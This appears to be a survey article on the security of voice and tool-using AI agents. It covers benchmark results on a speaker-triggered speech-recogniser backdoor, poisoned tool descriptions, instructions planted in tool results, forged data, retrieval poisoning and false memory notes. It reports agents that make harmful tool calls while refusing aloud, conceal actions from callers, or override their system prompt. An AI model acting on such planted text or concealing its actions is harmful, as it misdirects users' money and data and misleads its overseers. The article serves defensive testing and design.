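Saying "no, stop" may silence a voice agent without stopping a money transfer it has started. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes stopping the speech from stopping the task and finds that few benchmarks check the state of the task after an interruption. Google's software for live voice models leaves much of this problem to the company that runs the agent. After an interruption, the server can notify the company's software that certain tool calls should not have run. According to pub.dev's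 *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, the software may then try to undo their effects. It can reverse some actions, such as freezing a card, but not others, such as sending an email.

In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gave each of five commercial agents five tasks and withdrew one while tools were still running. An agent passed if it didn't announce the result of the withdrawn task. Over 20 conversations per agent, GPT-Live passed 40%, Grok Voice 3.0 passed 85%, GPT-Realtime 1.5 and Gemini 3.8 Live each passed 90%, and GPT-Realtime 2 passed 95%.

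These figures don't show whether the withdrawn task still ran, so a security test has to inspect the backend after the call. An agent would pass if it made a payment the customer had cancelled and never mentioned it, even though the customer would be worse off than if the agent had admitted it.

The design in *AdaptDuplex* (2026) invalidates a request's identity as soon as the agent cancels it, so a late result can't re-enter the conversation as current. But the backend may already have completed the request. If the software discards the late result, the agent may tell a customer that it cancelled a payment that actually went through. The software should keep a record of the result, and the agent should check the account before it confirms a cancellation.

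### Agreement by accident

Listeners often say "ok" or "uh-huh" to show they are paying attention. Popoca Moran and colleagues played such sounds while their agents were speaking. The cascaded agents stopped talking 47 times out of 50 and sometimes treated the sound as an answer. An "ok" led directly to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, but in none of the 15 GPT-Live calls.

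In one call, a trucker asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent had only got as far as "sixteen..." in its offer when an "ok" came over the line, and the agent recorded a deal at 16,500. The log contained the agent's whole planned message, including a final question about whether the trucker agreed, followed by "Ok." Anyone reading the log later would think the trucker had heard the question and accepted. In a call with a bank, the "ok" might come from a television in the customer's room.

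The researchers ran both frameworks with default settings and didn't test the options each has for ignoring these sounds. *PACE* (2026) offers a more direct remedy by correcting the model's record of the conversation to match the audio the caller actually heard, which it can do before a tool call takes effect. Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that ordinary code also check that the final amount was heard in full and that the other party accepted it with more than an "ok" spoken over the agent.

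### A backdoor triggered by one person's voice

Someone with access to a speech model's training can deliberately make the model produce false transcripts. In *You Are the Trigger*, published in October 2026, researchers at Imperial College London built a backdoor that responds to one person's natural voice. Once the model is in use, the victim activates the backdoor by speaking, so the attacker doesn't need to play a sound or make a call.

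The researchers first trained each model to distinguish between speakers. They then taught it to give false output for the target and correct transcripts for other people. The training used two minutes of real recordings of the target and 18 minutes of cloned speech, while the tests used real recordings from other sessions. In the simplest version, the model replaced everything the target said with a fixed phrase. These are the results for Whisper-medium, a widely used recogniser, averaged over three training runs:

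| Target | Triggered by the target | Triggered by other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 0% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 0% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 0% |

The attack worked even better on NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser, with 97.0% success on Dench and no false triggers on the same set of other speakers. Similar voices caused more false triggers, and the Watts backdoor responded to 10.9% of recordings from the 16 people whose voices were closest to hers. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that combines speech and language, was much less selective and produced the attacker's phrase on 26% of recordings in one standard test set, which a buyer would probably notice.

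Telephone audio made the attack unreliable. When the researchers removed the frequencies that a traditional phone line doesn't carry, the success rate on Dench fell from 90.2% to an average of 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points across the three training runs. That average and spread are possible only if the backdoor worked at most about 2% of the time in one copy of the model and at least 96% of the time in another, so a company can't rely on its phone line for protection.

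### The $5,000 transfer

For the bank test, the researchers trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to the transcript of anything Dench said. Whisper-medium added it for 93.2% of her recordings and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B for 77.4%. Text agents with access to a sandboxed bank then read up to 96 of the altered transcripts from each speech model. The table shows the share of these transcripts for which each agent made the transfer.

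| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These percentages count only transcripts that contained the request. Multiplying them by the insertion rate gives an estimate of how often Dench's speech would lead to a transfer. For Whisper with Opus, this is 0.932 × 0.823, or about 77%. GPT-4o's 57.3% is particularly rough because its results varied widely between training runs. The figures in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for execution, don't match the detailed results.

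The transfer request appeared in the user's own message, so the agents had little reason to refuse it, and training a model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't help. Checking the caller's voiceprint wouldn't help either, since the right person is speaking. A newer agent might question a transfer unrelated to the rest of the message, but the attacker could choose a request that fits the conversation better.

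A subtler backdoor added or removed "not", the kind of change that did the most damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It succeeded on 35% of suitable recordings. It also raised Whisper's word error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%, so a buyer who knew the original figure could notice the increase. The fixed-phrase backdoor in Parakeet raised error rates by less than two percentage points on every test.

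### Why retraining helped Whisper more

Retraining on clean audio rewards a model for transcribing everyone correctly, which can erase the link between one voice and the attacker's output. The researchers tried this on backdoors for two targets, using three sets of recordings:

| Model and target | Before retraining | Parliamentary speech | Interviews without the target | Interviews including the target |
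|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Nobody has established why the Qwen backdoor lasted longer. The attacker's real recordings came from the same collection as the interviews used for retraining, so retraining on interviews may have altered the backdoor more directly than retraining on parliamentary speech did. That could explain some of the differences between the columns, but not why Whisper lost its backdoor in every case. Two targets are also too few to show why Watts's backdoor survived better than Patel's.

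Adding the target's voice removed the backdoor every time, but a company that suspects tampering usually won't know whose voice to add. The researchers also tried software that disguises the speaker's voice before recognition. It worked well until they included disguised recordings in the attacker's training data, after which the attack's success rate rose to between 53% and 99%.

### Testing and protecting the recogniser

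A company choosing a recogniser should measure errors on amounts, names and negations separately, using many voices and its own phone line. Varied voices also give it some chance of finding a backdoor, but only if the target or someone who sounds similar is among them. It could ask likely targets, such as executives, to record samples. If a backdoor responds to half of a person's recordings, and each is independent, five recordings reveal it with probability

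$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

A test works better with a few recordings from each of many people than with many recordings from only a few. An attacker could evade the test by making the backdoor respond rarely, since the attacker may need only one transfer.

A second recogniser can check live calls. If only one transcript contains a transfer request, the software can suspend the transfer. The Imperial researchers didn't test this defence, but it should force an attacker to compromise both models or find another route. The recognisers should come from different suppliers, since Pipecat and LiveKit used the same one and both usually lost the same "five hundred". Recognisers that haven't been tampered with will still often disagree. If each gets 13% of amounts wrong independently, at least one will be wrong for about 24% of amounts, so the agent should respond to a disagreement by asking a question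 rather than ending the call.

Companies should also record where each model came from, who retrained it and which version is running. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that nobody has changed the file since the supplier published it, but not that the supplier trained it honestly. Retraining in-house may remove a backdoor, but it gives a malicious insider a chance to add one. Companies should therefore repeat their tests after every update.

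Confirming critical values aloud catches some errors. Ray and Barres's agents improved by 14 to 31 percentage points across all three call conditions when their instructions required spelling, read-back and correction, which added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. When agents chose whether to verify, they corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. Checking each field separately and allowing retries also helped, but in an identity check an impostor would learn which detail was wrong. The read-back may itself contain a mistake, as when Bogavelli and colleagues caught GPT-Realtime-1.5 reading a ten-digit identifier as nine digits.

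Spoken confirmation is weakest against a backdoor, because the same compromised recogniser transcribes the customer's "no". If the customer instead approves on their own screen, or at least by pressing a key, the approval doesn't depend on the recogniser.

Timing tests need scripted interruptions. The tester withdraws a request before, during and just after the tool call, then compares the backend's records with what the agent told the caller. *DuplexLedger* (2026) adds long pauses, casual "okay"s and background remarks that are relevant to the task but meant for someone else. The agent passes only if none of these additions changes the task.

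## Attacks through tool definitions, arguments and results

A voice agent can recognize every word correctly and still make a harmful tool call, because the language model's input includes tool descriptions and results as well as the caller's request. AudioHijack caused tool calls by altering sound, but an attacker who can write to the descriptions or results doesn't need to alter the sound.

Suppose a landlord who is driving asks a voice assistant to pay the invoice that a plumber emailed that morning. The assistant needs at least two tool calls, one to find the email and one to make the payment. Things can go wrong at six points:

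1. The model reads the tool descriptions. If an outside supplier wrote one of them, it may contain an instruction to the model.
2. The model chooses a tool. A malicious supplier can offer one that looks like the best match for the request.
3. The model fills in the arguments, such as a payee and an amount. A call in the right format can carry the wrong values.
4. The backend decides whether to run the call. It may check only what the assistant has permission to do, and this assistant can read every email and pay anyone.
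5. The tool returns the email. Anyone who knows the landlord's address could have written it.
6. The model copies the account number from the email into the payment call, so a false number in the email misdirects real money.

The landlord then hears that the payment has gone through, and has no reason to doubt it.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Developers can connect an agent to other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model descriptions of tools. The model relies on these descriptions of what each tool does, but the user normally never sees them. Reviewing a supplier once isn't enough. *LLM agents security duality* describes an attack that made agents choose the attacker's tool by putting malicious tool documents on MCP servers that had already passed review.

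In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) measured how readily four small open models follow planted instructions. Each model had to pick the right tool for each of 172 ordinary requests. The researchers then added a malicious tool to the list, along with an instruction to call it. They put the instruction in the user's request, put it in every tool's description, or split it between the descriptions and the tools' code, which the models could also read.

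| Model | Correct calls, no attack | Attack success: request | Attack success: descriptions | Attack success: descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 84% | 56% | 12% | 1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 58% | 23% | 2% |

Granite 3.3 never followed the instruction in the user's request, but it followed the one in the tool descriptions about half the time. Testers who tried an agent built on it only by phone might have concluded that it was immune to prompt injection.

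Two of the eight defences worked well against poisoned descriptions. In one, a second model rewrote each description from the tool's code, which cut attack success to zero. A company can do this only if the supplier shares the code. The other defence added a secret-key signature to the name of every approved tool, so software could reject calls to any other tool. It blocked every call to the malicious function. However, Llama 3.2 couldn't copy the signatures accurately, so many of its legitimate calls failed. Signatures also wouldn't help if a poisoned description steered the model to an approved tool, such as one that sends email.

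Detectors built on language models were less useful. One caught every injection in the user's request with no false alarms, but it didn't help against poisoned tools. Another caught every poisoned tool but also flagged many clean ones. A third checked whether the chosen call suited the request and flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack.

### Instructions inside results

Tool results are open to many more attackers, because tools often return text that strangers wrote. Reco, a security company, hid an instruction in a note on a customer record that Claude Fable 5 read while preparing a follow-up message. The system prompt said to treat record fields as data and never follow instructions in them. The model still looked up another company's deals, and its stated reason was to avoid a conflict with an existing deal. This is a single case from a vendor, with no success rate, but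 a phone agent that opens a customer's record during a call reads the same kind of note.

Researchers have measured this weakness in text agents since 2024, mainly with the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues describe in *RAISED* (2026). InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which tool output contains an instruction to do harm or steal data. AgentDojo gives agents tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and Slack) and also measures whether they complete the user's task.

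Which model appears safer can depend on the benchmark. Gemma 4 12B had an attack success rate of 1.0% in InjecAgent's basic setting and 39.5% in AgentDojo. Nemotron 3 Nano's rates were 26.7% and 11.7%. Nemotron completed only 48.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, compared with 84.5% for Gemma, so its lower attack success rate there probably reflects limited competence as well as resistance to attacks.

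A model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were only weakly related to capability. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, whereas outsiders usually wouldn't. But the rates include every exploratory attempt, so they understate how often a finished attack can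 succeed.

Some newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The article also cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

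A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, so a coding score is weak evidence about a phone agent built on the same model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

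### False data without instructions

A model that ignores planted instructions can still act on planted false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo. Of 935 attacks with planted instructions, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks with false data.

These attacks make a model mistake an outsider's text for information from a trustworthy source. An email tool returns a sender field, which the email service fills in, and a body, which the sender writes. Ordinary software separates the two by exact punctuation rules. A language model applies those rules only approximately, so it may read part of the body as a second email from someone the user trusts. The landlord's assistant, asked to pay the plumber, could then mistake a fake invoice for the plumber's and pay the attacker's account.

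Choi and colleagues express the attack as an equation. The model receives instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$, and the attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. The attack succeeds when the model responds almost as if the text belonged to the trusted part:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\; D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\; D_U))$$

These attacks contain no instructions for defences to detect, and one input filter flagged none of the 108. A second defence, a model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, let 94 through because the actions matched. It referred the other 14 to a human, but in 13 cases it gave an unrelated reason, which could mislead the reviewer.

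The attacker needs to know only roughly how the tool lays out its data, which is easier to learn for a public email tool than for a bank's private records. In separate tests on six models, imitations of a complete record succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, and incomplete ones 12% to 20%.

An attacker can also give the agent false information. In one test in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a forged email thread made it appear that the user had approved a data request, and the agent sent confidential data to the attacker. The same forgery might fool a person, though they might remember never having approved the request.

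### Chains of plausible steps

Several harmless-looking results can combine to cause harm. In another DTap test, an email added a change of emergency contact to the user's to-do list, and a Slack message added a deposit payable to the emergency contact. A calendar note contained an instruction to work through the list. The agent made the attacker the emergency contact and then sent them the deposit. Both steps might have been approved if they had been checked separately.

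DTap simulates more than 50 services and has 6,682 tasks. Of these, 2,806 are legitimate, 1,998 involve an attack by a third party, and 1,878 involve a malicious user. An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times, stopping if it worked on GPT-5.1 in a framework such as OpenAI's Agents SDK. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks on other agents and used code to check whether the harm had occurred. Almost all the agents refused the same harmful goals when the researchers stated them plainly.

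| Framework and model | Third-party attack success | Malicious-user attack success | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
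| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition, largely because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on one agent. The two GPT-5.2 rows suggest that the rate depends on the software around a model as well as the model. But that comparison may be unfair to OpenAI's framework, since the attacker had developed its attacks on it.

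Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded more often than planted emails, web pages and similar content. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was 63.4% for descriptions and 26.7% for planted content. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 31.4% and 19.7%. Combining the two methods raised the rate against GPT-5.2 from 50.1% for descriptions alone to 65.6%. *Agentao* (2026) cites a similar finding from a benchmark of real MCP servers, where workflows with several servers and turns created risks that isolated injection tests had missed.

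### From text agents to phone calls

All of these findings come from text agents. They apply to a voice agent only if its tool descriptions and tool results reach the model as text, as they do in cascaded systems and can in speech-to-speech systems. For example, the model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) receives the user's speech as audio, but its tool definitions as text and its tool results as structured data.

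An attacker also has to be able to write something that the agent reads during a call. This is much easier when the agent reads emails or customer notes than when it only looks up train times.

The voice model must also be about as easy to mislead as the text model, and this is the least certain condition. *From Text to Voice* found that scores on one tool-calling benchmark fell by only 1.8 to 4.8 points when the requests were spoken, so ordinary tool-calling skill carries over well, but it didn't test attacks. A company that chooses a small, fast model for its phone line can't assume that the model resists attacks as well as Opus 5 does.

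Concealment is easier by phone, because a caller hears only what the agent says and can't scroll through its tool calls. Even a refusal may be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often made a harmful tool call and then refused the request, perhaps because these frameworks send several tool calls at once. Wang and colleagues also describe models that refuse a request aloud while making the prohibited tool call. A tester who grades only the audio would count both cases as successful defences.

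### How a platform can defeat a sound model

A model that resists every injection can't protect callers if someone can replace the code around it. The flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies also use to build voice assistants, made this possible. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), the original report on it, explains how permission to edit one agent could give an attacker control of others:

1. Developers could add their own Python code to an agent. The permission to edit its playbook, which guides its conversations, was enough to do this.
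2. All agents with such code in the same cloud project ran it in one shared environment, which Google managed.
3. Code from one agent could overwrite the file that ran the custom code for all of them.
4. The attacker's version could then read conversations, send them to an outside server and make any of the agents ask users for their passwords.

The attacker could then restore the original code in the console while the altered file kept running. Customers' logs didn't record the change. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker had to be an insider or control a developer's account, so a stranger couldn't have done this over the phone. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the flaw in June. A Google spokesperson says in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the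 company doesn't know of any customers who were compromised.

Researchers have found other cases in which access to an agent gave too much access to the platform. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes a flaw that let someone with access to a Dialogflow agent take over the more powerful account that ran it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) lists a missing permission check that could have let some users take over a whole cloud project. Google patched this flaw in March 2026. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that default permissions on Google's Vertex AI gave an agent read access to all the stored files in a customer's project.

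Test calls wouldn't reveal these problems, so testers also need to check who can edit each agent, which agents share an environment, and what the accounts that run the agents can access.

### Limits outside the model

Telling a model which text to distrust is a much weaker defence than removing the text or blocking the action. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared these approaches on two very small Qwen3 models. In one test, a tool result contained an instruction to take a forbidden action. The models complied in 15 of 16 trials with no defence and in 11 of 16 when markers labelled the result as data. They never complied when software first deleted the forbidden action from the result. In a separate privacy test, the models leaked another customer's secret more often with the markers, in 9 of 16 trials compared with 3 without them.

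The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the test counted only exact matches and a model can hardly name an action that it hasn't seen. Alpay and Alpay's formula for combining defences is more widely useful:

$$\text{risk} \leq r\,\bigl(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the share of attacks that get past the filter and reach the model, and $p_{\text{open}}$ is the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action. $\delta$ is the highest rate at which the model would propose that action without having seen the attack, and $r$ is the largest share of forbidden proposals that the final check misses. If the filter misses 20% of attacks, the model obeys 10% of those, $\delta$ is negligible and the final check misses 5% of forbidden proposals, the risk is at most 0.1%. But the final check may not distinguish a payment based on false data from a normal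 one. In that case $r$ is close to 1, and the upper limit on the risk rises to about 2%.

Least privilege limits the damage by giving the agent only the tools that a task requires. An assistant summarising emails doesn't need to make payments. The landlord's request requires both tools, though, so neither can be removed.

Argument validation can help with such requests if it checks more than the format. Code can supply some values itself, as it did with the account number in VAmoS Part Deux, and restrict others to an approved list, as ScopeGate did. Neither method helps when the landlord pays someone new.

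A stricter approach separates trusted from untrusted content. In a system called CaMeL, the main model plans the task without reading untrusted text. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts values such as an account number. Software records where each value came from, and can refuse to send money to an account that appeared only in an email. Choi and colleagues tested this and other defences against false data:

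| Defence for GPT-5.2 | Attack success | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules for tool arguments (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where values came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but left the agent unable to do most of its work. The unpredictable labels prevented attackers from forging particular fields but not from adding a false item to a list, so a caller who asked for last month's total spending could still get a wrong answer.

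Training can make a model ignore planted instructions with less loss of performance on legitimate tasks. Dhouib and colleagues' method reduced attack success on Gemma in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while completion of benign tasks fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. An earlier method, SecAlign++, gave similar protection but reduced completion to 77.3%. Models trained with older methods sometimes stopped when a legitimate task required them to follow a tool's guidance. One stopped partway through a password change requested by the user and asked them for the verification code, which the undefended model had retrieved with its tools. The researchers tested only attacks that took no account of the defence, so an attacker who studied the trained model might succeed more often.

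### What a spoken "yes" confirms

Asking the landlord "Shall I pay the plumber?" confirms very little, because it leaves out the amount and the account. Adding them helps only if they're correct. If the model takes them from a forged invoice, the question and the payment will contain the same false account number, and the landlord may approve the payment in good faith.

Choi and colleagues found similar problems with on-screen approvals. Claude in Chrome asked users to approve a click but didn't say what it would click on. Three coding agents justified their commands with the forged data, which made the commands look safe. Those users could at least have stopped to check the original page, which a driver using a voice agent can't do.

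The spoken question may also differ from the tool call, since the model generates both. A safer design has ordinary code write the question:

1. The model proposes a call, and the software stores it without running it.
2. The code looks up the payee in a trusted record and puts the details into a fixed sentence, including a warning if the landlord has never paid that account.
3. If the landlord agrees, the software runs the stored call. Any change to the arguments cancels the approval.
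4. The code reports the outcome from the backend's record.

This guarantees that the landlord approves the call that will run, but not that the account belongs to the plumber. Few people know a tradesman's account number by heart. Long arguments are difficult to confirm by ear. Someone who agrees to "send Sam the summary" won't know about a second recipient unless the confirmation names every recipient, and few people will want to listen to a whole attachment.

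If the assistant often asks questions, people will probably learn to say yes without listening, so it should save questions for actions that are costly or hard to undo. The assistant could prepare a first payment to a new account and hold it until the landlord has parked and can compare the account number with an earlier invoice or ring the plumber.

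## Poisoned documents and stored records

A forged invoice misleads an agent during the task that involves reading it, but text planted in a company's document collection or a customer's record can stay there for months.

Suppose a bank customer asks a voice agent, "What number do I call about a payment I don't recognise?" If the agent reads out a number from a planted document, the customer will ring the attacker and probably answer any security questions the attacker asks.

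### From a spoken question to an answer

Once the speech recogniser has produced a transcript, a cascaded agent looks up the answer in four steps:

1. The software uses the transcript as a search query, or the language model writes a shorter query from it.
2. A program called a retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. It has already done the same for every passage in the collection.
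3. The retriever ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, and returns the top few, often five.
4. The software adds those passages to the language model's input, and the model writes the answer that the caller will hear.

The ranking in step 3 depends on a similarity score,

$$S(q, d) = \text{sim}\bigl(f_Q(q),\, f_D(d)\bigr),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_D$ turn the query $q$ and the passage $d$ into embeddings. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, and takes no account of whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

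Some systems skip the transcript. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark of spoken search, describes retrievers that convert speech directly into an embedding.

### Retrieved, then believed

In 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must return the planted text for the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. The overall rate is the product of the two:

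$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured both retrieval and the model's answers on 100 questions that people had typed into Bing. Their simplest attack planted one sentence stating a false answer. The retriever returned it for 99% of the questions, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false answer in only 32.2% of those cases, for a final success rate of 32%. A tester who checked only the search results would have overestimated the attack's success rate about threefold.

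They also tried more elaborate texts, and a version of the model trained to reason before answering:

| Planted text | Retrieved | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 99% | 32% | 24% |
| Command to ignore the other passages | 95% | 65% | 32% |
| Passage supporting the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 99% | 58% | 51% |
| Imitation of a model's own reasoning | 89% | 56% | 61% |

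Reasoning helped a lot against commands. It made little difference to the last two attacks, where the changes are small enough to be due to chance. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that a model can resist planted instructions and still accept planted data.

An attack can also get its text retrieved but fail to make the model give the attacker's answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested an older method that optimises text only for retrieval. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the retriever returned this text every time, but the models gave the attacker's answer for only 2% to 6% of questions.

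### How much an attacker has to plant

PoisonedRAG reached 97% success on Natural Questions with five texts per question planted among 2.7 million genuine ones. A retriever that returns five passages may then return only planted text, which helps explain the high rate. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one planted text per question, the attack's success rate was 52% to 69% on four GPT models.

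The CorruptRAG attack plants a single text that presents the correct answer as out of date. The simpler of its two versions succeeded on 89% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with GPT-4o and 97% with GPT-4o mini, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in between. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference, so the additional genuine passages did not offset the planted one.

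*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) plants an invented account of how the accepted answer changed. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The highest figures come from an unrealistic test, in which 100 planted documents shared a collection with only 115 to 127 genuine passages. In a more informative test with 9,139 genuine passages, the retriever returned a planted document for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The models therefore seem to have followed the planted text in more than nine out of ten cases where they saw it.

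These rates don't carry over well from one set-up to another. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the simpler version of CorruptRAG succeeded only 28% to 58% of the time.

Some newer models are harder to mislead but often decline to answer. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) ran five attacks on two question sets. GPT-4o mini gave a planted answer 32% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so only 3% to 10% of the time, but it declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions. The figures cover only attacked questions, so they don't show whether the planted text caused those refusals. If it did, an attacker who only wanted to stop the bank's agent from helping people would have succeeded.

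PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG all assume the attacker can add text to the collection and knows what people will ask. None requires the attacker to read the collection or have access to the language model. CorruptRAG's attacker also needs the correct answer, which is easy to get by asking the agent.

Getting write access is the hard part for the attacker. If the bank's agent searches only pages that the bank's staff wrote, the attacker has to be an insider or take over an employee's account. An agent that also searches public websites or suppliers' manuals is much more exposed. Customer records may be the easiest to reach, because an agent that keeps notes writes something down after every call.

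### A false note for the next call

A caller could use those notes to attack a later call:

1. The caller mentions that a manager has excused them from one-time codes. The agent can't confirm this and does nothing about it.
2. After the call, a program summarises the conversation and saves the summary. It shortens "the caller says they are excused from codes" to "excused from codes".
3. In the next call, the agent retrieves the note along with the bank's own data about the customer.
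4. The agent skips the code.

The agent handled the first call correctly. The damage happened in step 2, when an unverified claim became a fact in the record.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) treats databases and application records as places where an attack can persist, alongside the memory features of AI assistants. Stored text has no effect until the system reads it back, so a delayed attack adds a third factor:

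$$P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each factor for text assistants. They gave an assistant a document with planted text that tried to make it save a false memory about the user. They then opened a new conversation, without the document, and asked for something related. These are the results for memories meant to change the assistant's actions, such as where it sends files:

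| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

When the new request had nothing to do with the false memory, the system retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time.

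Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mostly at the first stage. Once a false memory was in the record, the model used it in 60% of cases. A bank that runs such a model on notes written by an older system would therefore lose much of the protection. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could act on it, and a tester who stops at the refusal would miss this.

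The memory system's design matters as well as the model. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted text in one tool result and followed it through five memory systems while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna carried out later tasks. They ran a basic attack and one optimised for each memory system.

| Memory system | Saved, basic attack | Retrieved in later tasks, basic attack | Later tasks hijacked, basic attack | Later tasks hijacked, optimised attack |
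|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti nearly always stored the planted text but often failed to return it. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had saved the text word for word but retrieved only short facts that omitted it. Mem0 extracts facts before it saves anything, which may be why it failed to store the planted text more often than Graphiti did.

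The attack worked less often when the memory was full of ordinary material. In a separate test that mixed several kinds of task, adding about 50 earlier conversations cut the hijacking rate for every system, to between 0% and 5.3%. The agent using Memora still followed the attacker at least once in 45% of runs. Many bank customers call only occasionally, so their records may hold too little ordinary material to weaken an attack much.

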